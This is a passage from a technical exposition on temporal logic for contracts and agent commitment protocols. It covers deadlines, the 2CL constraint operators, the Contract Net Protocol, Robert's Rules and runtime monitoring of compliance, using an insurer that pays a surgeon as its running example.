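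The delays can also grow without limit even if the insurer pays every bill. It could pay the first bill after one day, the second after two, and so on, and still satisfy the constraint. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) defines the maximal response time as the smallest number k such that at most k clock ticks pass between each request and the next grant. For the insurer with growing delays, no such finite number exists.

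People who write F seldom mean to allow this. According to Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, designers tend to read F B as "B within k steps" for some unspecified k. Plain LTL can express any particular bound, but *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) points out that it cannot require the wait to be bounded without naming the bound. Kupferman and colleagues therefore add a "prompt eventually" operator. A system satisfies a formula with this operator if a single k works for all its runs. The insurer with growing delays fails, because any k is too small for some of its bills.

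For a creditor this is still a weak guarantee, since k may be ten thousand days. It is more useful to a payment system designer who wants to rule out growing queues before choosing a deadline. Even then, the guarantee depends on other parties. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness* studies processes that take turns, and finds that a process can be sure of a bounded response only if its turn comes within a bounded time. Similarly, an insurer that pays through a bank can promise payment within a bounded time only if the bank's processing time is bounded.

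### Payment within 30 days

Contracts normally solve the problem by naming the limit. The bounded operator F≤d B is true at state i if B is true at that state or a later one, no more than d units of time afterwards. "The insurer shall pay within 30 days of the bill" becomes

G(bill → F≤30 pay).

If the bill arrives on day 3, a payment on day 33 satisfies the formula and a payment on day 34 does not. A payment on day 1 does not count either, because it comes before the bill.

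If a run has exactly one state per day, ordinary LTL can express the same rule. F≤0 B is just B, and for larger limits

F≤d B = B ∨ X F≤(d − 1) B.

On day 3 the insurer must satisfy F≤30 pay. If it does not pay that day, it must satisfy F≤29 pay on day 4, and so on until day 33, when it must pay that day. Written out in full, F≤30 pay contains 30 nested uses of X. The formula counts states, not days, so if the log records three states on one day, the insurer loses two days of its time to pay.

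Metric temporal logic avoids this by giving each state a time and attaching the limit to the operator. *A Decidable Timeout based Extension of Propositional Linear Temporal Logic* (2010) credits the approach to Koymans and gives the example of an operator meaning "eventually within 2 to 4 time units". A lower limit is useful when an employer must pay a salary between the 25th and the end of the month. The constraint requires a payment in that window but does not forbid an additional one before it. Data protection law's 72-hour limit for reporting breaches has the same form as the insurer's 30 days.

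F≤30 includes the thirtieth day, but *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* uses intervals that include their first moment and exclude their last. With times in whole days, an interval from 0 to 30 in that notation would make a payment on the thirtieth day late, so the contract's rule needs an upper end of 31.

Even with a time limit, one payment can count for several bills. If the surgeon bills on days 3 and 20, a single payment on day 25 is within 30 days of both. The version with claim numbers, G(∀x (bill(x) → F≤30 pay(x))), requires two payments.

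One can check the rule on a system by adding a clock that starts with the first unanswered bill and stops when the insurer pays. *Model Checking Classes of Metric LTL Properties of Object-Oriented Real-Time Maude Specifications* (2010) uses such a clock to check that a machine that helps a sedated patient breathe never pauses for more than two seconds. The bounded constraint G(p → F≤r q) holds if and only if the unbounded constraint G(p → F q) holds and the clock never exceeds r.

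The clock alone is enough if every run of the model lets time advance without limit. The unbounded constraint is there for models in which time can stall, with infinitely many steps in a finite period. In such a run, the clock might never reach 30 days even though the insurer never pays.

### After the deadline

G(bill → F≤30 pay) is false once day 33 has passed without a payment, and it stays false even if the insurer pays later. Paying on day 40 therefore has the same result as never paying, although most creditors would still want the late payment.

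Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, in *Meeting the Deadline*, distinguish duties that end at the deadline from duties that continue after it. The duty to submit a conference paper ends at the deadline because a late submission has no effect. Someone who fails to pay a traffic fine by the end of the month, however, still has to pay it. Governatori calls duties that continue after the deadline perdurant. Under the telecommunications code, a supplier has two working days to acknowledge a complaint made by email. A supplier that misses this limit commits a violation but must still acknowledge the complaint. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) gives achievement obligations four operators, according to whether they are preemptive and whether they are perdurant.

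In LTL, a perdurant duty, which persists after its deadline is missed, takes two formulas, G(bill → F≤30 pay) and G(bill → F pay). They must be checked separately because the first implies the second, so their conjunction is equivalent to the first alone. A payment on day 40 violates the first and satisfies the second, while an insurer that never pays violates both. The second formula has no deadline, so a contract needs a further deadline to make late payment enforceable.

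Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can instead represent the duity itself and record its violation as a fact. Broersen, Dignum and colleagues (2004) study such an operator in *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines*, and the same four researchers explain the choices behind it in *Meeting the Deadline*. They write O_a(ρ ≤ δ) for "agent a must achieve ρ before δ occurs". The deadline δ is an ordinary proposition, such as "the month has ended", not a number of days. The logic is branching, so a state may have several possible futures. A special proposition Viol(a) marks the states in which a is in violation, and E_a ρ means that a acts so that ρ is true in the next state.

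By the simpler of their two definitions, O_a(ρ ≤ δ) holds now if every possible future satisfies

¬(¬E_a ρ U (δ ∧ ¬Viol(a))).

This means that in every future that reaches the deadline, either a has already acted to achieve ρ or there is a violation at the deadline. Because of E_a, a payment to the surgeon by somebody else doesn't count as compliance by the insurer. Dignum and colleagues give the example of a person who has to write a paper's introduction and whose impatient co-author writes it instead. They leave open whether that should count as compliance. A logic can use ρ without E_a to count it as compliance.

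On this definition, the duty persists after the deadline. If "the month has ended" remains true, the insurer is in violation in every state from the deadline until it has paid. But the definition has a flaw related to vacuous satisfaction. Suppose the insurer has no contract but, out of generosity, will pay the surgeon before the end of the month in every possible future. No future then reaches the deadline without payment, so the formula is true, and the insurer is obligated to pay under the definition merely because it will pay anyway.

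Dignum and colleagues' second definition tries to tie violation more closely to failure. It requires that the deadline arrive in every future, with no violation before it. An agent that has acted by then is never in violation afterwards, and one that has not is in violation for ever. The duty ends at the deadline either way, so an insurer that pays late, on day 40, no longer fulfils any duty, and its violation stays on record. They concede that permanent violations fit poorly with ordinary practice, in which a debtor can make up for a breach.

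The definitions also differ on deadlines that never come. Suppose an insurer must pay before a patient's discharge, but the patient is never discharged. Under the first definition the obligation is empty, because it is never checked. Under the second there is no obligation at all. Dignum and colleagues mention a third possibility, that the insurer must still pay at some point. LTL's weak and strong until operators offer a similar choice. If the discharge never comes, ¬discharge W pay requires no payment, while ¬discharge U pay still requires one.

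Repeated duties are harder to express because Viol(a) identifies the agent but not the duty, so it is the same for a tenant who misses January's rent and one who misses February's. Under the second definition, this leads to a contradiction if a tenant owes both payments and misses the first, because the January duty makes Viol(tenant) true from then on, while the February duty requires it to be false until the end of February.

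Dignum and colleagues suggest giving each obligation its own identifier, but point out that this removes the logical connections between obligations. For example, an obligation to pay a conference fee should conflict with a later ban on paying for any conference, but with unrelated identifiers it no longer does. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) presents a later logic with indexed violations, but still reports that its obligation operator behaves oddly with deadlines and repeated obligations.

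## Ordering constraints among facts and commitments

In the Contract Net Protocol, a participant p can offer to do a task for an initiator i by taking on the commitment C(p, i, assigned, solved). Like the insurer's promise to pay, this commitment leaves the order of events open. Unless someone cancels it, it requires only F assigned → F solved, so p also keeps it by solving the task before i assigns it.

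More commitments of the same kind do not impose an order. Suppose i also takes on C(i, p, solved, assigned), a commitment to assign the task if p solves it. Together, the two commitments require that the task be both assigned and solved, in either order, or neither.

Baldoni, Baroglio and Marengo (2010), in *Commitment-based Protocols with Behavioral Rules and Correctness Properties of MAS*, consider nesting one commitment inside another. For example, a merchant could commit to commit to a sale once a customer commits to buy. However, the merchant is free never to take on the outer commitment, so the customer cannot rely on it. With a protocol rule, which both parties accept when they join, the customer can expect the merchant's commitment as a right.

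### The operators of 2CL

Baldoni and colleagues write such rules in 2CL (Constraints among Commitments Language). A 2CL protocol consists of roles, the facts and commitments that can hold, the actions and their meanings, and the constraints. Each constraint has the form "A op B", where A and B are facts, commitments, or combinations of them built with "not", "and", "or" and exclusive "or". A run is legal if it satisfies all the constraints and the debtors keep their commitments.

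Marengo (2013), in *2CL Protocols*, defines six operators, each with a negative form:

| Constraint | Formula | Formula of the negative form |
|---|---|---|
| A correlate B | F A → F B | F A → ¬F B |
| A co-exist B | (F A → F B) ∧ (F B → F A) | (F A → ¬F B) ∧ (F B → ¬F A) |
| A response B | G(A → F B) | G(A → ¬F B) |
| A before B | ¬B W A | G(F B → ¬A) |
| A cause B | G(A → F B) ∧ (¬B W A) | G(A → ¬F B) ∧ G(F B → ¬A) |
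| A premise B | G(X B → A) | G(X B → ¬A) |

"Before" is the precedence constraint, "response" is the response constraint, and "cause" combines the two. "Correlate" and "co-exist" do not constrain order. "Premise" requires that if B holds in a state, A holds in the state just before it.

The original tables have U where this one has W, because Baldoni and colleagues use U for the weak until. Marengo makes this explicit by defining a separate symbol for the strong until. If a tool interpreted U as the strong until, a Contract Net in which nobody ever calls for proposals would be in breach.

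Constraints can refer to commitments as well as facts. Marengo's version of NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods, contains the rule

(goods ∧ C(merchant, customer, pay, receipt)) before pay.

The customer may pay only after a state in which the goods have arrived and the merchant is bound to send a receipt for the payment. Another rule requires a quote before the customer commits to pay. This rule must list the commitment in two forms, C(customer, merchant, goods, pay) and C(customer, merchant, pay), because they are unrelated propositions in LTL.

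### Testing the negative forms

Marengo wants the negative formulas to be conditional, so that if A happens, B must not. They are therefore not plain negations of the positive ones, since the negation of F A → F B is F A ∧ ¬F B, which would require A to happen.

However, the table has fewer distinct rules than rows. "If A, then never B from now on" and "if B now or later, then not A" are contrapositives, so G(A → ¬F B) and G(F B → ¬A) are equivalent. The negative forms of "response", "before" and "cause" are therefore the same constraint. The negative forms of "correlate" and "co-exist" are also equivalent to each other, as Baldoni and colleagues noticed in 2010.

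Their 2010 table had a different formula for "A not before B", ¬A W B, which means "B before A". A run in which only A happens satisfies the later formula but not the older one. The run "B, A, B" satisfies the older formula, but the later one rejects it because B follows A. Marengo says explicitly that "A not before B" is not meant as another way to write "B before A".

Yet one of Marengo's examples seems to need the older meaning. A participant in a debate who does not want to speak must wait until the debate opens to say so. Marengo writes this as "refused not before opened", or G(F opened → ¬refused). If "opened" is a lasting fact, F opened is true throughout any run in which the debate opens. The formula then forbids refusing at any point in that run, even after the opening, when the participant should be free to refuse. The constraint "opened before refused", or ¬refused W opened, expresses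 the rule correctly.

The six negative formulas also become equivalent when A and B are lasting facts. If both eventually hold, then from some state on they hold together forever, and all six formulas are false. If at most one ever holds, all six are true. A designer who uses only lasting facts therefore has one negative operator, "not both". The formulas differ when A and B are events, or commitments that end.

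### The Contract Net Protocol

Baldoni and colleagues give the protocol's actions these meanings:

| Action | Effect on the social state |
|---|---|
| i calls for proposals | creates C(i, p, assigned) |
| p proposes | creates C(p, i, solved) |
| p refuses | makes "refused" true and releases i from C(i, p, assigned) |
| i accepts | makes "assigned" true |
| i rejects | makes "rejected" true and ends both commitments |
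| p delivers | makes "solved" true |
| p reports failure | makes "failed" true and cancels C(p, i, solved) |

Nothing in this table prevents p from delivering before anyone has called. The order comes from three constraints:

- C(i, p, assigned) cause (C(p, i, solved) xor refused)
- C(p, i, solved) cause (rejected xor assigned)
- assigned cause (solved xor failed)

After a call, p must propose or refuse. After a proposal, i must reject or accept, and after an acceptance, p must deliver or report failure. Because "cause" includes "before", no response may come before the action it responds to. The constraints set no deadline for a response, and other actions may happen in between.

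**Lazy and zealous participants.** Changing one operator in the rule about calls produces a different protocol with the same actions. The table shows which short runs satisfy that rule under each operator.

| Run | cause (standard) | before (lazy) | response (zealous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| call, propose | yes | yes | yes |
| call | no | yes | no |
| propose | no | no | yes |
| propose, call | no | no | yes |

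With "before", p may ignore a call but may not propose without one. Marengo compares this to a call for papers, whose organisers do not expect a reply from everyone on the mailing list. With "response", p must answer a call but may also propose without one, like a company that advertises. In the last run, p does not need to propose again because its earlier commitment is still in force when the call arrives.

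A bidding procedure may need to let a participant announce early that it will be unable to do a task, while preventing it from delivering a solution that nobody has ordered. Baldoni and colleagues do this by changing the assignment rule to "assigned response (solved xor failed)" and adding "assigned before solved".

Marengo suggests that using "before" in the rule about proposals would similarly allow a lazy initiator i, who may leave a proposal unanswered. Whether this works depends on the commitment that a proposal creates. If it creates the unconditional C(p, i, solved), an ignored participant p has no legal way to discharge or cancel the commitment, because the rule about assignment forbids p to deliver a solution or report failure before i has assigned the task. In Marengo's version, a proposal creates C(p, i, assigned, solved), so p owes nothing until i accepts. The early announcement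 of failure would also free p, since it cancels the commitment.

The xor in these rules does not always rule out doing both things, because F(B xor C) needs only one state, now or later, in which exactly one of B and C holds. In the run "call, propose, refuse, reject", C(p, i, solved) holds after the proposal and "refused" does not, which satisfies the rule about calls. The refusal then releases i from C(i, p, assigned), so the rule no longer applies. The participant has both offered to do the task and refused it, yet the run satisfies all three constraints.

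The xor between "solved" and "failed" works only because these facts, once true, stay true. After both hold, no later state has exactly one of them, and "assigned" also stays true, which keeps the rule active. Marengo's version uses an ordinary "or" and adds separate constraints, such as "refused not co-exist C(p, i, assigned, solved)", which exclude doing both in any order.

**Commitments that end too soon.** Marengo also replaces the initiator's commitment with a lasting fact, "called". The rule about calls becomes

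called cause (refused ∨ C(p, i, assigned, solved)).

Read literally, the rule rejects even the orderly run "call, propose, accept, deliver". When i accepts, C(p, i, solved) replaces the conditional commitment. From then on, "called" is true, "refused" is false and the conditional commitment never holds again, so the response half of the rule fails.

*A Generalized Commitment Machine for 2CL Protocols and its Implementation*, by Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, describes software that avoids this problem. The software accepts only constraints on conditions that persist, and it records a permanent fact, created(C(…)), whenever an agent creates a commitment. If the rule refers to that fact instead of the commitment, the orderly run satisfies the rule.

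### Robert's Rules of Order

Baldoni and colleagues test 2CL on a harder case, Robert's Rules of Order, a widely used manual of meeting procedure. A chair decides who has the floor (the right to speak) and calls for a vote after the discussion. Their action definitions give a meaning to asking for the floor, speaking and voting, but allow agents to perform these actions in any order.

The central guarantee is that nobody loses the chance to speak. In Marengo's version, the rule for each participant is

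(refused ∨ discussed) before vote_called.

Each participant has a rule that can be satisfied by either refusing the floor or speaking, so the chair must wait for all of them before calling the vote. The 2011 version uses "cause" instead of "before", so it also obliges the chair to call the vote eventually.

The rule for casting votes, "vote_called before voted", lets participants abstain. Replacing "before" with "cause" would make voting compulsory.

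Two other rules use operators that Baldoni and colleagues call persistent, and which are missing from Marengo's later table. A participant who gets the floor keeps it until finishing:

G(floor → (F discussed ∧ (floor W discussed))).

The part after the arrow is a longer way of writing `floor U discussed`. No two participants x and y may have the floor at once: `G ¬(floor(x) ∧ floor(y))`.

The 2011 list also contains a mistake that is easy to make with negated conditions. It uses "discussed cause ¬floor" to express that participants lose the floor after speaking. The response half is right, but the other half, "discussed before ¬floor", means that ¬floor may not hold until the participant has spoken, so the participant must have the floor from the first state. No one has the floor when a meeting begins, so every ordinary meeting would break the rule. "Discussed response ¬floor" is enough.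 Marengo's list omits the rule, but little is lost, because in the 2011 version the action of finishing a speech already takes the floor away.

### Conditions or actions

2CL constrains the facts and commitments that actions bring about, whereas other languages constrain the actions themselves. Munindar Singh's "before" relation, written a · b, means that events a and b both occur, in that order. ConDec, Pesic and van der Aalst's graphical language, later known as Declare, places LTL constraints between activities.

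Singh's relation is stricter than the 2CL operator with the same name. If neither event happens, "a before b" and "a cause b" are both true, but a · b is false. If only a happens, "a before b" is true, but "a cause b" and a · b are false. For events that occur at most once and never simultaneously, a · b corresponds to F(a ∧ X F b).

Marengo's argument that most 2CL operators have no easy counterpart in Singh's logic seems too pessimistic. The logic also has "or", "and", and, for each event b, a complementary event, written here as no-b, which rules out b for the rest of the run. So no-b ∨ a · b means "b only after a", and no-a ∨ a · b means that b must follow a. The logic can less easily capture a condition that comes and goes, such as having the floor, because events in the logic never repeat.

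The 2CL authors' main argument for conditions is the shop whose rule "paid before sent" still works when it accepts a second means of payment. If the rule names actions, someone has to change

pay-by-card · send-goods

to

(pay-by-card ∨ pay-by-cash) · send-goods,

and do the same in every other rule about payment. Forgetting one leaves some paying customers without their goods. A condition also covers cases where several actions together do the job of one, for instance if two instalments make "paid" true.

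Rules about actions have advantages that Baldoni and colleagues do not discuss. An auditor can check them directly against a log of events, without first agreeing on what each event counts as. They can also distinguish a second payment from the first, which a lasting fact such as "paid" cannot do. And they exclude new actions by default, so somebody has to approve a new action for each purpose. By contrast, if the shop adds payment by cheque and declares that handing over a cheque makes "paid" true, every rule that relies on "paid" treats cheques like cash, even though a cheque can bounce.

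The choice need not be the same for every rule. Baldoni and colleagues point out that a designer can give an action an extra fact, such as "paid_by_card", and write a 2CL constraint on that fact. The designer can then normally write rules on conditions, and still refer to the method of payment in the rules that depend on it.

They also object that ConDec's constraints define the process instead of regulating behaviour that already has a meaning. The software translates the constraints into an automaton that generates the permitted sequences, and no separate part of the specification explains what the activities count as. This matters less for a company that designs its own workflow than for independent agents, who need to know what they commit to by performing an action.

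### Committing to an order

Suppose a rule requires a physician's referral before surgery, and the surgeon operates without one. Marengo and colleagues point out that the rule alone does not settle who is at fault. Perhaps the physician should have acted sooner, or perhaps the surgeon should have waited. Their language, REGULA, answers the question by placing the order inside a commitment:

C(surgeon, patient, referral · surgery).

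The surgeon, as debtor, is now accountable to the patient for the whole sequence. If the physician takes on the commitment instead, the physician is accountable for the sequence, even if it is violated because the surgeon operates too early.

Such a commitment becomes simpler as events occur. After the referral, only C(surgeon, patient, surgery) remains, and after the surgery the surgeon has kept the commitment. If the surgery comes first, no later event can produce the required order, and the surgeon has violated the commitment.

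The order can also appear in the condition of a commitment. Marengo and colleagues write the promise to reimburse a patient who obtains approval before a procedure as

C(insurer, patient, approve · perform, reimburse).

A patient who has the procedure first and asks for approval afterwards gets nothing. But ordering the events in the condition does not restrict when the debtor acts. Marengo and colleagues use C(insurer, surgeon, perform · bill, pay) for an insurer that pays a surgeon only after an operation. By their rules, a payment before the operation fulfils this commitment and ends it, so the commitment has the same gap as C(p, i, assigned, solved).

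Their treatment of Robert's Rules contains the remedy, which is to repeat the condition in the promise:

C(insurer, surgeon, perform · bill, perform · bill · pay).

An early payment makes the promised sequence impossible, but the insurer violates its commitment only once the surgeon has operated and billed, because the condition is unmet until then. If the surgeon never operates, the insurer has paid for nothing but has not broken its commitment. The constraint "operated before paid" would reject that run as well.

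A commitment to an order can also conflict with a constraint. In *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations*, Marengo and colleagues imagine a railway that requires passengers to punch their tickets before travelling, and a passenger who commits to travel first and punch the ticket on arrival. No run satisfies both the rule and the commitment. The paper leaves open how to determine in general which commitments a set of rules permits. For a single commitment to an order, an LTL satisfiability checker could test whether any run satisfies both the rules and the commitment.

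### Control and safety

A debtor who promises a sequence of events often depends on other people for some of them. Marengo and colleagues therefore define when an agent controls a sequence, and use control to define when a commitment is safe for its debtor.

An agent has innate control over an event that it can perform itself. It has social control over somebody else's event if that other agent can perform the event and has committed to do so, on a condition that the first agent controls. Control over compound expressions builds on this:

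- To control "r or u", an agent must control at least one of them.
- To control "r and u", it must control both.
- To control r · u, it must control r and, once r has happened, control u.

In one example, a physician promises a patient with heart trouble that a laboratory will carry out tests and a specialist will then evaluate them. The physician can do neither task. A commitment from the laboratory to test gives the physician social control over the testing. A commitment from the specialist only to evaluate is not enough, since the specialist could give an opinion before the tests. The physician needs the specialist to commit to test · evaluate, in which the evaluation follows the tests.

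The commitment C(x, y, r, u) is safe for x in either of two cases: x can make sure that r never happens, or x will control whatever remains of u by the time r has happened. By this definition, C(surgeon, patient, referral · surgery) is unsafe unless the physician has promised to refer the patient. A more modest promise,

C(surgeon, patient, no-surgery ∨ referral · surgery),

is safe without anyone's help, because the surgeon can always decline to operate. It is the precedence constraint in the form of a commitment, and the surgeon answers only for operating too early.

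Marengo and colleagues' own example concerns the chair in Robert's Rules. Suppose that by opening the debate the chair commits, unconditionally and to every participant p, to the following:

(ask · give · speak · call) ∨ (no-ask · call).

Suppose the chair commits that either participant p asks for the floor, gets it and speaks before the chair calls the vote, or p does not ask and the chair calls the vote. This commitment is unsafe because p can ask for the floor and start speaking before the chair gives it. Both alternatives then become impossible and the chair is in violation, although the chair did nothing wrong and p never promised to wait.

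The chair could obtain a commitment from each participant to ask · give · speak. Or it could make its own commitment conditional:

C(chair, p, ask · give · speak, ask · give · speak · call).

This commitment is safe because, by the time its condition holds, only the call for votes remains, and the chair can make that call itself. But a participant who speaks out of turn can no longer meet the condition, so the chair no longer owes that participant a vote under this commitment.

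A safe commitment can still fail, for example if the chair forgets to call the vote. Marengo and colleagues prove only that a safe commitment has at least one continuation in which it stays safe, until its condition becomes impossible. Social control also assumes that others keep their word. If the laboratory breaks its promise to test, the physician is still accountable to the patient but has a claim against the laboratory.

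### Preventing violations or punishing them

Regimentation is the usual term for making a violation impossible, for instance by making "has the floor" a precondition of speaking. The alternative, enforcement, leaves the violation possible and attaches consequences to it.

Marengo observes that a precondition in a specification does not by itself prevent anything, because the specification does not control the agents' code or voices. If someone without the floor starts talking in a meeting room, everyone there can still hear it. Preventing an action requires an intermediary that controls the channel, such as online meeting software that can refuse to pass on the message. Without one, a specification with the precondition leaves out runs that can occur, and the designer overlooks the ones that go wrong.

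A 2CL constraint such as "floor before talking" works with both approaches. If there is an intermediary, it can block any action that would break the constraint. Otherwise, an observer can use the constraint to identify violations.

Baldoni and colleagues also see some value in leaving violations possible. They imagine a summer school where everyone must speak English. A French student speaks French to a colleague whose badge identifies her as French, because they will understand each other better. The student risks not being understood, since the colleague may have picked up her roommate's badge by mistake. Regimentation would remove both the risk and the benefit. That may be a good trade for a payment system, where a single early transfer can be costly to recover, but less so for conversation.

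REGULA can express enforcement as a further commitment. When the assembly opens, the chair commits to each participant to punish any other participant who speaks without ever getting the floor or before getting it:

C(chair, p, (speak(q) ∧ no-give(q)) ∨ speak(q) · give(q), punish(q)).

The creditor is p, not the offender q, so the other participants can hold the chair to account if it leaves an offence unpunished. The commitment is safe for the chair because the chair can carry out the punishment itself. It is also fair to q in one respect, because q can always avoid punishment by staying silent until the chair gives it the floor. Marengo and colleagues check this with their definition of control.

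## When a breach can be detected

An auditor who reads the insurer's log partway through a contract sees only the beginning of a run. If the log so far contains a payment but no operation, the insurer has broken ¬pay W operate, and no later event can change this. If it contains a bill but no payment, the auditor cannot yet tell whether G(bill → F pay) holds, because the payment may still come.

### Safety and liveness

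A condition on runs is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that already proves the violation. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, call such a beginning a bad prefix, meaning that all its infinite continuations violate the condition. A good prefix is a finite beginning whose infinite continuations all satisfy the condition.

The precedence constraint is a safety property. If a run violates ¬pay W operate, the first payment occurs in some state n, and nobody has operated in state n or earlier. States 0 to n form a bad prefix, because any later operation comes too late. No shorter prefix is bad, since the insurer could still have waited.

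The response constraint G(bill → F pay) is a liveness property, which means that any finite beginning of a run can be extended to satisfy it. If the beginning is followed by a state with a payment and there are no more bills after that, every bill has a payment at or after it, so the constraint has no bad prefixes. It has no good prefixes either, because any beginning can also continue with a bill that the insurer never pays. On an unending run, finite observation therefore can't determine whether the constraint is satisfied or breached.

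If "billed" and "paid" stay true once they become true, the first payment determines whether there has been a breach. But linear temporal logic allows "paid" to become false again, so a monitor can decide at the first payment only if someone adds the assumption that these facts last.

The strong until combines both kinds of property. A premature payment proves a breach of ¬pay U operate. A run in which nobody ever operates or pays also violates the formula, but no finite beginning of that run proves the violation. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart discuss a formula of the same shape in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. Their formula, ¬p U init, requires that nothing bad (p) happen before a program calls its initialisation function. A monitor can report a violation if p comes first and satisfaction if the call does. They count a formula as monitorable as long as a definite verdict is still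 possible, and they reject the popular belief that monitoring suits only safety properties.

By that definition, G(bill → F pay) is not monitorable at any point of any run. This limitation is serious because the formula is an instance of the response pattern, the most common pattern in the survey by Dwyer and colleagues. Adding a deadline removes this limitation. For example, *Evaluating Compliance* (Chesani, Gavanelli and colleagues, 2018) includes a rule with a limit of ten time units.

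### Constraints and commitments

Baldoni and colleagues argue that an observer can detect a broken commitment only at the end of the interaction, if the commitment is still in force in the final state. They describe a constraint as "like a boundary that should not be crossed", so an observer can detect its breach during the interaction.

This is true of "before" but not of "response". The table applies the same test to the other 2CL operators.

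| Constraint | Breach detectable during the run | Breach never detectable in an unending run |
|---|---|---|
| A before B | B with no A by then | none |
| A premise B | B with no A in the state just before | none |
| A response B | none | A with no B then or later |
| A correlate B | none | A with no B at any time |
| A co-exist B | none | one of them without the other |
| A cause B | B with no A by then | A with no B then or later |
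| the negative forms | the excluded combination | none |

All three rules of the standard Contract Net Protocol use "cause". An observer can therefore detect a participant that proposes without a call, but can never prove that a participant that hasn't answered a call will not answer it later.

The claim about commitments is also too general. For example, a surgeon who has committed to the sequence referral · surgery is in breach as soon as the surgery happens before the referral. When a breach can be detected depends on whether the promise or rule is a safety property.

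Elsewhere in the same paper, Baldoni and colleagues make the weaker claim that adding constraints lets observers detect some violations during the execution as well as at the end. This is correct and a good reason to add them. But a designer who writes "response" still needs a deadline or a definite end to the interaction.

### Runs that end

Most dealings between an insurer and a surgeon do end. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) studies LTLf, a version of LTL for runs with a last state. LTLf keeps LTL's syntax and operator definitions, except that F, G and U cover only states up to the last one, and X a is false at the last state because no next state exists.

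"Eventually" now means before the end, so a bill still unpaid when the run ends is a breach. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that "liveness" is not entirely suitable as a name for F a here, since the word usually refers to properties that nobody can check on a finite run.

Some formulas change their meaning on a finite run. G F pay no longer requires payments to keep coming, only a payment in the last state, because every earlier state then has a later payment as well. An insurer that owed a monthly retainer could skip every instalment except the last. The response constraint, however, still requires a payment at or after each bill.

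X also needs care at the end of a run. One formula for "each payment needs a fresh approval" contains G(pay → X(¬pay W approve)). If the run "approve, pay" ends with the payment, there is no next state, so X is false and the formula rejects an orderly run. The weak next operator avoids this because it is true if its argument holds in the next state or there is no next state. The stricter X may sometimes be the right choice. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) gives the example of a delivery agent that must charge immediately after every low-battery signal, G(low → X charge). A run that ends on a low-battery signal violates this rule.

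Somebody also has to decide when the run ends. If the insurer and the surgeon renew their contract every year and nobody closes the log, an unpaid bill never becomes a breach. Closing the log on 31 December makes that day the deadline for every bill, including one that arrived that morning.

### Four verdicts

While a run is in progress, a monitor has to allow for the run stopping now or continuing in any possible way. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses four verdicts, based on whether the run would satisfy the formula if it stopped now and whether any continuation could change that.

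| If the run stopped now | Some continuation changes the result | No continuation changes it |
|---|---|---|
| it would satisfy the formula | satisfied for now | satisfied for good |
| it would violate the formula | violated for now | violated for good |

Exactly one verdict applies at each point, and when the run ends, the current result becomes final.

For the response constraint, "violated for now" means that a bill is outstanding, which is not yet a breach. Bauer and colleagues designed their monitors for unending runs and gave them only three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. Such a monitor would report "inconclusive" both before the bill arrives and while it is unpaid, but an accounts department needs to tell the two apart.

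### Rewriting the rules after each state

Bauer and Falcone describe a method called progression, which rewrites a formula after each state as the condition that the rest of the run must satisfy. A monitor that uses it does not have to store the whole run. In the rules below, a′ and b′ are the results of rewriting a and b.

- A proposition becomes "true" if it holds in the current state, and "false" if it does not.
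- X a becomes a.
- F a becomes a′ ∨ F a.
- G a becomes a′ ∧ G a.
- a U b becomes b′ ∨ (a′ ∧ (a U b)).

For ¬, ∧ and ∨, the monitor rewrites each part separately. It rewrites the weak until like the strong one, so a W b becomes b′ ∨ (a′ ∧ (a W b)).

Suppose the surgeon's bill arrives in the current state, without a payment. The part inside G is bill → F pay, which is equivalent to ¬bill ∨ F pay. Here ¬bill becomes false because bill is true. F pay becomes false ∨ F pay because pay is false, and this simplifies to F pay. The rule for G then adds the original formula, giving F pay ∧ G(bill → F pay), which means the insurer must pay this bill and any later ones.

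The next table shows both constraints on the orderly run. The monitor finds the verdict by evaluating the remaining formula as if no more states followed, so G and W formulas count as satisfied, and F and U formulas as violated. "True" and "false" are final.

| State | Event | Remainder of ¬pay W operate | Remainder of G(bill → F pay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | ¬pay W operate (satisfied for now) | G(bill → F pay) (satisfied for now) |
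| 1 | approve | ¬pay W operate (satisfied for now) | G(bill → F pay) (satisfied for now) |
| 2 | operate | true (satisfied for good) | G(bill → F pay) (satisfied for now) |
| 3 | bill | true (satisfied for good) | F pay ∧ G(bill → F pay) (violated for now) |
| 4 | pay | true (satisfied for good) | G(bill → F pay) (satisfied for now) |

If the insurer had paid in state 1 instead, ¬pay W operate would have become false ∨ (false ∧ (¬pay W operate)), which simplifies to "false". The operation in state 2 would not have changed this, because "false" stays "false" whatever happens next.

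If two bills arrive before a payment, the remainder contains two copies of F pay. Bauer and Falcone warn that formulas can grow in this way as events accumulate, but say that simplification usually prevents it. Here the monitor only has to delete the duplicate, which also explains why a single payment settles both bills.

Bauer and Falcone mainly study systems where no single monitor receives all the events. In the insurance example, the hospital might record operations and the insurer payments. A monitor at the insurer cannot treat "operate" as false just because it is missing from the insurer's log. In their method, the monitor keeps what is unresolved as a condition on the previous state and can send it to a monitor able to resolve it. The verdict may arrive late, but in their experiments the monitors exchanged considerably fewer messages than a central monitor would have needed. The method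 assumes that all components work in step on a shared connection, which is plausible inside a car but less so between a hospital and an insurance company.

### The same monitors as automata

The same few remainders keep coming back. The precedence constraint only ever leaves three different formulas, and the response constraint two. A programmer can therefore work out all the rewriting in advance and store it as an automaton with one mode for each remainder. The automaton for ¬pay W operate starts in "waiting":

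| Mode | Neither event | pay alone | operate, with or without pay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | waiting | breached | free | satisfied for now |
| free | free | free | free | satisfied for good |
| breached | breached | breached | breached | violated for good |

The automaton for G(bill → F pay) starts in "settled":

| Mode | Neither event | bill alone | pay, with or without bill | Verdict |
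|---|---|---|---|---|
| settled | settled | owing | settled | satisfied for now |
| owing | owing | owing | settled | violated for now |

The second automaton has no mode with a final verdict. The insurer moves back and forth between "settled" and "owing" for as long as the run lasts.

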